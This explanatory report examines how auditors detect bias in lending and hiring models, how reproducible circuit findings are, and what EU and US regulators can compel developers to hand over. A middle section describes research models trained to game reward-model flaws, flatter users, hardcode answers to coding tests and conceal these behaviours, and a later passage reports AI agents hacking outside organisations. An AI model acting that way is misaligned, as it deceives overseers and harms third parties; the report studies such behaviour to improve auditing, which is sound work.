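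Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations for each pair just before the model answered, and averaged the differences. This average difference can be called the racial pattern. Its length grew from near zero at the start of the model to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. In the two layers where the researchers compared it with the activations themselves, it was only about 1% of their size.

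To find out whether the pattern could affect decisions, they used steering, adding between 5 and 40 times the pattern to the model's activations:

new activations = original activations ± strength × racial pattern

They tried this on 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-sounding names. Pushing those 32 towards the pattern for Black-sounding names at 40 times strength reversed nearly all the approvals, but only in layers 18 to 24 of the model's 48. Steering in later layers did little, even though the pattern was longest there. The researchers therefore took the pattern from a late layer and added it at layer 24 at 10 times strength, which reversed every approval. They concluded that the late pattern contained information relevant to the decision and was not just accumulated noise.

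The multipliers of 10 and 40 are not directly comparable, because the late pattern appears to be much longer than the one from layer 24. Ten times the late pattern may be a stronger push than 40 times the layer 24 pattern.

The effect was also uneven. Steering refused applicants with Black-sounding names towards the White pattern rarely got them approved, and the other combinations had little effect either. In a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, the asymmetry was in the opposite direction, and approvals of applicants with Black-sounding names were the easiest to reverse. In a third, Llama 3.1 8B, steering did not reliably reverse decisions, because the model stopped answering coherently when the steering was strong enough to matter. These differences make it hard to interpret the pattern as a single prejudice that all three models learned.

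As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of names that were both White-sounding or both Black-sounding. The resulting patterns were much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, so an ordinary change of name does not explain the main result. However, a smaller pattern multiplied by the same number also steers the model less, which may partly explain why fewer decisions were reversed. Steering with random patterns the same size as the racial one would help to separate the effects of race and size.

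Tripathy and Buckmann could not tie the signal to specific features. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features that people can try to label. At the four layers they examined, the features that differed most between the two groups had no clear connection to race. The model may spread the information over many features, or the tool may have been too coarse to isolate it.

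Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, give some support to the first possibility. They studied three models and found neurons connected with words for racial groups, but reversing those neurons' activity left much of the biased behaviour in place. An auditor might therefore be able to show that a racial signal can affect decisions without being able to identify which components carry it. Separate analyses of a model's circuits can also disagree.

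### Does hidden bias matter if the decisions are equal?

A signal that reverses decisions only when someone amplifies it many times may play no part in real decisions. In the mortgage study, the pattern was 1% of the activations' size, so amplifying it 40 times produced a change about 40% as large as the activations. Changing the name on a real application alters the activations far less than that.

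Suppose a model approves anyone who scores above zero, and the racial pattern lowers the scores of applicants with Black-sounding names by 0.05. If one of these applicants would otherwise score 1.5, the model approves them anyway. Amplifying the pattern 40 times lowers their score by 2, to -0.5, so the model refuses them. In ordinary use, the pattern changes the decision only for those who would otherwise score between 0 and 0.05. There may be nobody in that range, but if one applicant in 500 is, then 200 out of every 100,000 lose a mortgage because of their names.

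Steering would reverse the first applicant's approval in both cases, so a lender cannot use it to determine which case it is in. The lender could find out by comparing enough matched applications, but 1,500 pairs are too few to reliably detect a gap of one in 500, or 0.2 percentage points.

The law also applies to a model's decisions rather than its internal representations. Model B has a debt neuron but does not refuse anyone for debt. Similarly, a model may encode an applicant's likely race without using it against them.

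Differences in how a model represents people internally can be a poor predictor of differences in how it treats them. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, asked models from six families to recommend books, films and games to users whose histories were identical but whose stated gender, age or race differed. The correlation between the size of the internal differences and how much the recommendations changed rarely exceeded 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. Steering the models to shrink the internal differences, by up to a factor of eight, made the recommendations differ more in every condition tested. A regulator that required small internal differences could therefore make outcomes less equal. Karvonen and Marks judged their edit by how it changed interview rates, which avoids this problem.

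In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction in the internal representations of three language models that reflects how expert a person seems. Candidates from different demographic groups differed in their positions along it, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. Steering Gemma-2 2B along this direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to 24.8%. The models therefore represent expertise in a way that can affect hiring, but these results don't establish that the differences between groups are large enough to change any real decision. Fuentes and Mueller say only that such biases could in theory surface.

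The best reply to the objection is that companies keep changing their models and prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann found that new instructions could open a racial gap without mentioning race, although the size of the gap varied widely between attempts. A small amount of retraining could open one too. Both attacks were meant to produce bias, and they were not tried on a model without the internal signal. The results show that equal outcomes can be fragile, but not that the signal causes the fragility.

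The hiring study is stronger evidence of fragility because nobody was trying to create a gap. Ordinary details about a company produced one in Gemma-3 12B, the model that approved mortgages almost equally. But this gap favoured Black candidates, whereas steering the same model towards the pattern for Black-sounding names had turned mortgage approvals into refusals. The tasks are different, so the results do not contradict each other, but a prediction of the hiring result based on the mortgage experiment would have had the wrong direction.

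Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such patterns at sensitive layers does not systematically change decisions. That seems too strict as a condition for using a model, since a model could fail this test without treating two real applicants differently. The test would be more useful as a warning. A lender that finds a strong racial signal has good reason to test more versions of its prompt and to repeat the matched-pair test after any retraining.

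### Searching for a hidden objective

The researchers in the hiring and mortgage studies knew they were looking for race or gender, but an auditor may have to find a problem that nobody has described. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this by planting a secret objective in a model and asking four teams to find it.

The objective concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the language model on documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The language model learned to exploit these flaws to get higher scores, and the researchers also trained it to conceal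 this.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so this comparison doesn't show that the weights made the difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, attributes success largely to samples of the training data. A regulator that secured access to a model's weights but not its training data might therefore lack what helped the teams most.

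Four teams are also too few to compare methods reliably, and people cannot repeat the task once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can attempt the same task many times. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigators. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to finding it. The researchers had developed the investigator on this task, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

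The public replication shows why evidence from internals can be hard to use. Simple methods based on outputs failed to reveal the objective, but Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature inside the model that became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or exploited other flaws. In the original model, however, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

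### When internal access is worth having

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator examined each model with different tools and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied document openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

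Tools that read or altered activations helped on the models easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more effectively in concealment, the tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

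These results do not rule out a larger benefit for human experts, because the investigator sometimes failed to act on useful evidence. In one case, internal features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator did not work out that the model was cheating on coding tests by writing the expected answers into its programs. The comparison also understates how much access the best tool needs. The tool counts as black-box because it uses only text, but it requires removing the chat format, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

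Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more directly by training small neural networks to perform three kinds of audit with different amounts of data and internal access. The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender refuses one group more often should usually ask for more records before the weights.

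Internal access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, a dishonest developer secretly returned the model's answer for a different input, as a lender might answer a query about applicant 5 with the decision for a similar applicant who was approved. Auditors who saw only the answers detected this no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made. Detection improved when they could see the model's raw score and activations, especially activations in the layer closest to the input. However, the models were small and simulated, and the developer did not try to forge activations to match the false answer.

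The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 100 examples and access to one internal layer, the auditing network had an AUC of 0.92 (0.50 is chance), slightly better than its 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal layers. But with the most data and full access, its average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. An auditor who tested such a detector on only one kind of lie could clear a model that lies in another way.

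## Would a second auditor find the same mechanism?

Suppose a court asks an expert what inside a lender's model caused a refusal, and the expert names a circuit in the early layers. The applicant hires a second expert, who uses the same model and software but identifies the late layers instead. The court can't safely rely on either finding until someone explains the difference. This is partly a problem of missing standards. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), claims to have audited an AI system are difficult to verify without widely used standards.

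Output tests are fairly easy to repeat, because a second auditor can submit the same applications and recalculate the same rates. Finding a circuit involves many more choices, and each can change the answer.

### One model, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In a standard exercise, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the analyst has to find which of the model's 32,491 connections produce it.

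The usual procedure is to disable connections, see how much worse the model's answers get, and keep the connections that matter most. The analyst has to decide how to disable a connection (such as by setting its signal to zero or substituting the signal from a different sentence), how to measure the effect on the answers, and how many connections to keep. Mahale identified seven such decisions, took the options for each from published tools, and ran 15,840 combinations under a plan fixed in advance.

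A simple program then turned each circuit into a statement like one a developer might include in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Each statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Just over half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the study's criteria, which left 7,561 statements.

Two combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, had 41.1% support, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers with 28.5%.

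The 73.2% is a flip rate, the chance that two analysts picked at random disagree:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analysts, n is the number who gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts split 4, 3 and 3 among three statements. The sum is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24, and N(N − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 24/90, or about 0.73. A regulator who consulted two of these ten at random would usually get different answers.

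Mahale also produced statements for people affected by a decision, such as refused applicants, few of whom care which layer a circuit is in. These statements begin with the part of the input involved. Even in the simplest version, which had only two possible forms, pairs disagreed 39.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if analysts chose by tossing a coin.

### Standardising the method

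A regulator could respond by telling every auditor to make the same choice. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain if all auditors agreed on one of the seven decisions.

| Decision that everyone makes the same way | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| How to measure the damage | 59.4% |
| How to disable connections | 70.1% |
| Which search method to use | 70.2% |
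| Where to set the cut-off for keeping connections | 70.7% |
| Which kind of altered text to compare with | 70.9% |
| How to word the test sentences | 72.3% |
| Which test sentences to sample | 73.1% |

No single choice comes close to solving the problem. Comparing only circuits of the same size helps much more, lowering the flip rate to 27.5%. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes is 42.3%, so the search methods do find something real. But the 27.5% figure understates the disagreement, because it includes 2,692 circuits so large that all those of a given size produced the same statement. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

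Mahale proposes a rule for when a developer may file a finding of this kind. The developer lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and runs them all. It may file the most common statement only if that statement's share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Mahale tested tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Even at 20%, 6,049 of the 7,561 statements would have had to match, and only 3,107 did.

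Under the rule, the regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct. But the developer writes the list, so it could leave out settings that contradict its preferred statement, and citations for the remaining ones would not reveal the omission. A regulator that adopted the rule would do better to write the list itself.

The result comes from one small, old model and one task, and Mahale does not claim that it holds for larger models. A repeat on a second small model is planned. The 73.2% figure also weights every surviving combination equally, whereas real auditors might learn from the same textbooks and make similar choices. And 52% of the surviving combinations used the same measure of damage, because the other measures rejected far more circuits. The rate could be quite different in practice, but a developer that has tried only one combination does not know its own rate.

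### When several mechanisms fit

Two auditors can identify different mechanisms without either making a mistake. Suppose a version of Model B had two identical postcode neurons, either of which was enough to cause a refusal. One auditor could remove everything except the first neuron and find that it reproduces every decision, and another could do the same with the second. Both circuits would fit the model's behaviour perfectly, so testing the fit more carefully would not show which is "the" mechanism.

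Maxime Méloux and others demonstrated the general problem in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every possible explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. A network could have several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

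Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, the two auditors of the modified Model B would both tell applicant 5 that the postcode caused the refusal. The ambiguity would matter if they agreed on the neuron but one interpreted it as measuring local defaults and the other as detecting race.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a harmless case in real language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a word-copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the differences may not mean that the models process the words differently. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

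Circuits that look different may do the same work, which could be an objection to Mahale's study. Mahale tested this by recording which examples each circuit got right. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, but pairs of circuits matched on only 60% of them, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy. This is a reasonable answer, but the circuits' accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95%, and a careful auditor would be unlikely to report one that was right only half the time.

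The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed for each model and changed the words, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Auditors who use the same method and settings may find circuits that differ only on the surface, but changing either may lead them to circuits that do different things.

Even with the same method, the choice of examples can change which circuit an auditor finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly drew new samples from the same data and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, the same as for two 100-connection circuits that share 72 connections. Results varied more in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger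 model, than in GPT-2 small.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 samples. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share 89 of them to exceed that threshold. In Mahale's study, where the method varied too, only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results don't rule out a single right circuit, because better estimates or more data might remove some of the instability.

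### Standards for auditing mechanisms

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a disagreement of this kind, in which two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. The first paper appeared in 2023 and the third in 2025, so a court would have had to wait a long time for the disagreement to be resolved.

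Lan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Martian, want researchers to review findings continuously on a shared platform, where they could post failed replications and other results that rarely become papers. Guidelines would come from these discussions. Early examples include running a method on a random model to check that it finds nothing there, testing explanations on new data, and reporting the cases where they fail. They do not want anyone to treat the guidelines as a definitive checklist, or to rely on the system before it has been tested in practice.

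That caution is sensible, because auditors who follow the same standard can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a standard told them to switch off one neuron at a time and report those that change the decision. The modified Model B would still refuse applicant 5 with either postcode neuron switched off, because the other is enough to cause the refusal. Every auditor would therefore report that the postcode neurons do not matter, and their finding would pass Mahale's filing rule with 100% agreement.

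Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule that might catch this error. Anyone who claims to have found a cause inside a model should list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if it were false. In this case, an auditor would have to write down the assumption that no other neuron does the same job, and a reader could ask whether anyone had checked it. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Two people who coded a larger set of 30 papers found no such section either, but they worked from titles and abstracts.

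*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a more technical approach: guaranteeing that a circuit stays the same when the examples used to find it change within set limits. This would address the instability that Méloux and colleagues found between samples. It would do little about the disagreement in Mahale's study, because almost none of that disagreement came from the choice of test sentences.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out eight requirements for the whole auditing process. Experts in the field where the model is used define what it must or must not do. Technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits, then translate the results into the experts' terms and estimate how much the explanation covers. If someone corrects the model, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no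 harmful side effects. According to the paper, current methods fail two of these requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage.

Translating a neuron's activity into a human concept is difficult. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, gives the example of a medical model with a neuron that activates for a 72-year-old patient. The neuron might represent age, medical risk or any number above 50. An auditor can separate the first two by testing a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. If the auditor skips this test and removes an "age" neuron that represents risk, the model loses information it should be using.

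*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging research on model internals by the decisions it makes possible. Its checklist includes whether a result holds across settings, works better than simpler methods and leaves the model's other abilities intact. On this view, two auditors might not need to agree on a circuit. If each edits a hiring model differently and both edits close a racial gap in interview rates, the employer has a result that anyone can check from the outputs. But this would not be enough for an applicant who wants to know why the unedited model rejected them.

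Developers could also avoid much of the problem by building models that are easier to inspect. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), by Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu of the company Lexsi Labs, calls for models made of separable modules, with fewer active parts and fewer unrelated concepts in each. Built-in "audit hooks" would permanently record which components produced each decision. An auditor could then examine a known module instead of searching the whole network for a circuit.

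Sengupta and colleagues accept that these constraints reduce what a model can do, and that the tools and trained staff for such audits do not yet exist at scale. Their proposal is still a design, so how much capability a model would lose is unknown. Lenders already use a modest version of it, the scorecard. Two auditors who look up the points a scorecard assigns for debt will find the same number.

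### Why absence is harder to prove

A lender accused of using postcodes will want to show that its model has no mechanism for doing so. To prove this, an auditor has to rule out every place the mechanism could be, whereas one good demonstration, such as changing a neuron and seeing refusals become approvals, is enough to prove that a mechanism exists.

Language models can contain backups, like the second postcode neuron. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that when researchers disable an important component, others sometimes contribute more and make up for the loss. An auditor therefore has to disable components in combination. GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than current models, has 156 main components. These make 12,090 pairs, 620,620 groups of three and about 9 × 10^46 combinations in all.

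The tools can also miss things. An auditor might use a sparse autoencoder to look for a feature that matches "race" or "postcode". Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. An auditor who found no postcode feature with the smaller one might have found it with the larger one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show how to report a negative result responsibly. They had found no evidence that models process rare and common words differently, so they checked whether their method could detect such a difference. They trained small models to follow two different rules, confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components, and found that the method detected the difference each time. They also calculated that the smallest advantage they had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to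 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They listed what they had not examined, including features inside individual components.

A lender's auditor could do the same by training a copy of the model to use postcodes and checking that the method detects this. If the method detects postcode use in the copy but not in the original, the auditor can report finding no postcode mechanism above a stated size in the components examined and on the applications tested. The stronger claim that the model never uses postcodes is realistic only for a model simple enough to read in full, such as Model A, which gives postcode a weight of zero.

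## What can a regulator compel a developer to hand over?

An auditor needs access to a model to test a claim about its internals, but the company that used the model to make a decision often doesn't have that access. Suppose a bank buys a scoring service from a vendor, and the vendor's software sends each application to a language model that a third company developed. The bank refuses applicant 5 and must tell the applicant why. But only the vendor knows how its software turns the model's answers into a score, and only the developer can inspect the computation behind those answers.

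Under Regulation B, the applicant can demand reasons from the bank but not from the vendor or the developer of the language model. The bank has to get what it needs from them by contract. The GDPR covers the vendor if the bank draws strongly on the vendor's score, and Colorado's new law will require vendors to give their customers some documentation. None of these laws clearly entitles the applicant to an answer from the developer.

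The EU's AI Act regulates how information passes along this chain. A company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the company that builds the system, which the Act calls the provider, on the information and technical access the provider needs. Developers of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many kinds of product, must also document their models' capabilities and limits for those companies. The 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council made breaches of the written-agreement rule punishable by fines. But the agreement only has to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art. Since there is no accepted way to establish a large language model's mechanism, a provider could hardly insist on an account of it.

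### What developers must write down

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must prepare the technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the AI Act and then keep it for ten years. Mahale quotes two of the items that come closest to an explanation: "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. The file must also cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, and signed and dated reports of tests, including tests for discriminatory effects.

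If a vendor had built Model B itself, describing the model's general logic would presumably mean disclosing that the score depends on defaults in the applicant's postcode. The vendor in the bank's supply chain could describe its instructions to the language model, the model's architecture and the results of its tests. That description could be true and complete even if nobody knew why applicant 5 got a low score.

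The bank would receive less than this. Under Article 13, deployers receive instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also include information that helps explain or interpret the output, but only "where applicable". The article's opening paragraph goes further and requires providers to design systems transparently enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A vendor might try to satisfy this by listing attributions beside each score, and a regulator would then have to decide whether unfaithful attributions meet the requirement.

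These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for lending and hiring systems. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers copies sold later. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new employers without preparing an Annex IV file. Vendors and regulators will probably argue about whether retraining the model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

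### What national authorities can inspect

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems. For systems that banks use in their financial services, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke (2024) reproduce the provision that establishes this in their commentary, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*.

An authority can examine the provider's documentation and the data it used to train, validate and test the system. Under Article 74, the authority can get the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and shows that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also have exhausted the tests and checks it could make from the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

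Even then, the source code of a neural network may not contain the rule it applies. Models A and B have the same code and differ only in their two weights, so an investigator who received the code without the weights could not tell which model the lender was running. Similarly, a large language model's code describes how to run the network, while the weights determine what it does.

Article 74 does not mention weights, although the Act mentions access to a trained model's parameters in its rules for notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some systems before sale. No notified body would examine lending and hiring systems, because their providers assess their own compliance. A provider could argue that legislators left weights out of Article 74 deliberately, since they mentioned parameters elsewhere in the Act. An authority could reply that the EU's general product safety rules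 let it demand technical data about a product and access to its embedded software.

The same product rules let an authority acquire a product under a cover identity to test or reverse-engineer it. Acquiring a hiring tool this way could be more useful than getting its source code for checking how it treats different groups, because the vendor would not know the customer was a regulator.

When one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, usually supervises the system instead of the national authorities. This would include a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, but not a bank's lending system. The amendments let the AI Office order such a company "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.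 The office can also order a company to retain data and documents, which might preserve the version of a model that made a disputed decision. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose penalties that grow daily.

The bank's vendor and its model supplier are different companies, so this power would not apply to them. A national authority that cannot finish its investigation without information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. The authority therefore receives only what another regulator selects, and it may not know what else it should have asked for.

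Bodies that enforce discrimination law can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain the documentation a provider has prepared under the Act. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, they can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. For example, an equality body could request matched-pair tests of a lending model.

Most of these powers formally took effect by August 2026, but they have little use yet in lending and hiring because the requirements there do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an authority cannot easily argue that it needs source code to check compliance with them.

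### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

The Commission has stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it request the documentation they must keep and any further information it needs to assess their compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the information it received is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

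Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more specific. The access required may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. It may extend to every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation came into force on 10 August 2026.

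A regulator can compel full white-box access, which Karvonen and Marks lacked for the commercial models in their hiring study. The developer may not impose technical restrictions that would materially impede the evaluation.

But the Commission can use this access only for the purposes of an evaluation under Article 92. That evaluation concerns the developer's own obligations, such as documenting its model and reducing systemic risks, and doesn't cover whether a bank treated applicant 5 lawfully. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so the Commission could perhaps investigate a model that discriminated on a very large scale, but a few disputed loans in one country would not be enough.

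The Commission also cannot yet compel developers to open many older models, including any that employers and vendors still use. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and may turn to formal powers if these are not sufficient, according to its FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

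The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, how they monitor use after release and how much access they give outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive another one, and then a fine.

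In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

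These are requests for information under Article 91. None of the reports describes the Commission ordering access to a model, so nobody knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights. The AI Office may also struggle to make full use of such access. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can appoint independent experts to help, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any model provider in the previous 12 months. Experienced evaluators often work with developers, so this sensible precaution could leave the Commission with few candidates.

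The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, could give evaluators access without an order. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. They promise to let independent evaluators study a model after release, including its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning. Developers may provide this access through a programming interface, so the promise does not guarantee access to the weights. The code also envisages access to activations for evaluation teams where appropriate, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that it does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. The code covers systemic risk, not credit or hiring decisions.

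### Subpoenas in the United States

No American agency has a power like Article 92, written specifically for getting access to AI models. Agencies rely on general investigative powers, which are broad but include few provisions specific to models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and can ask a court to enforce its demands. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).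 These demands are for records and testimony, so they are more like the European Commission's requests for information than an evaluation of a model.

The FTC could use the same powers on a vendor that made false claims about the fairness of its hiring tool. It could ask the vendor in writing how the tool calculates a score. Weights are electronic files, so a demand could in principle include them if they were relevant to the investigation.

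The agency can also act against a model without understanding how it works. In a 2021 settlement, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models the company had built from users' photos. The complaint was that Everalbum had misled users about its use of facial recognition and about keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, so the case did not depend on how the models recognised faces.

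### Bank examiners and courts

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, bank regulators can examine services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. An examiner could therefore ask the scoring vendor for its validation reports directly. It is less clear whether a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the vendor is performing a service for the bank. The regulator of credit unions lost a similar power over vendors when a temporary law expired at the end of 2001, so whether a regulator can get the vendor's reports may depend on whether the borrower applied to a bank or a credit union.

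Bank regulators treat an examiner's findings as confidential, so the findings also rarely help the applicant. The bank might correct its model without the people it has already refused ever learning that something was wrong.

In a lawsuit, the applicant's lawyers can use discovery to request electronic files the other side holds and to inspect, test or sample them, which could include running a model. They can also subpoena a company that is not a party to the case, such as the developer of the language model. A judge may refuse a request that would reveal trade secrets, unless the applicant shows a substantial need for the material.

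Courts have ordered this kind of disclosure when the stakes were high. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence in a murder case should be able to examine the source code of TrueAllele, software that interprets mixed DNA samples, under a protective order limiting who could see it. A borrower who was refused a small loan would find it harder to show that the benefit of disclosure justified the burden.

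The table summarises the scope of each power. The Article 13 and Article 74 rows will matter for most lenders and employers only from December 2027.

| Power | Documents | Test results | Query access | Weights | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's right to instructions (AI Act, Article 13) | Instructions for use | Accuracy and known limits | Not included | No | No |
| National authority (Article 74 and product safety rules) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by acquiring the product | Not mentioned | As a last resort |
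| AI Office, where one company provides model and system (Article 75a) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably, as part of "access" | As a last resort |
| Commission request for information (Article 91) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Commission evaluation (Article 92) | Through Article 91 | Through Article 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FTC investigative demand | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Possible in principle | Possible in principle |
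| US bank regulators | Yes | Yes | Probably, during an examination | Unclear | Unclear |
| Discovery in a US lawsuit | If relevant and proportionate | If relevant and proportionate | A judge can order it | A judge can order it | A judge can order it |

### Must a developer explain the mechanism?

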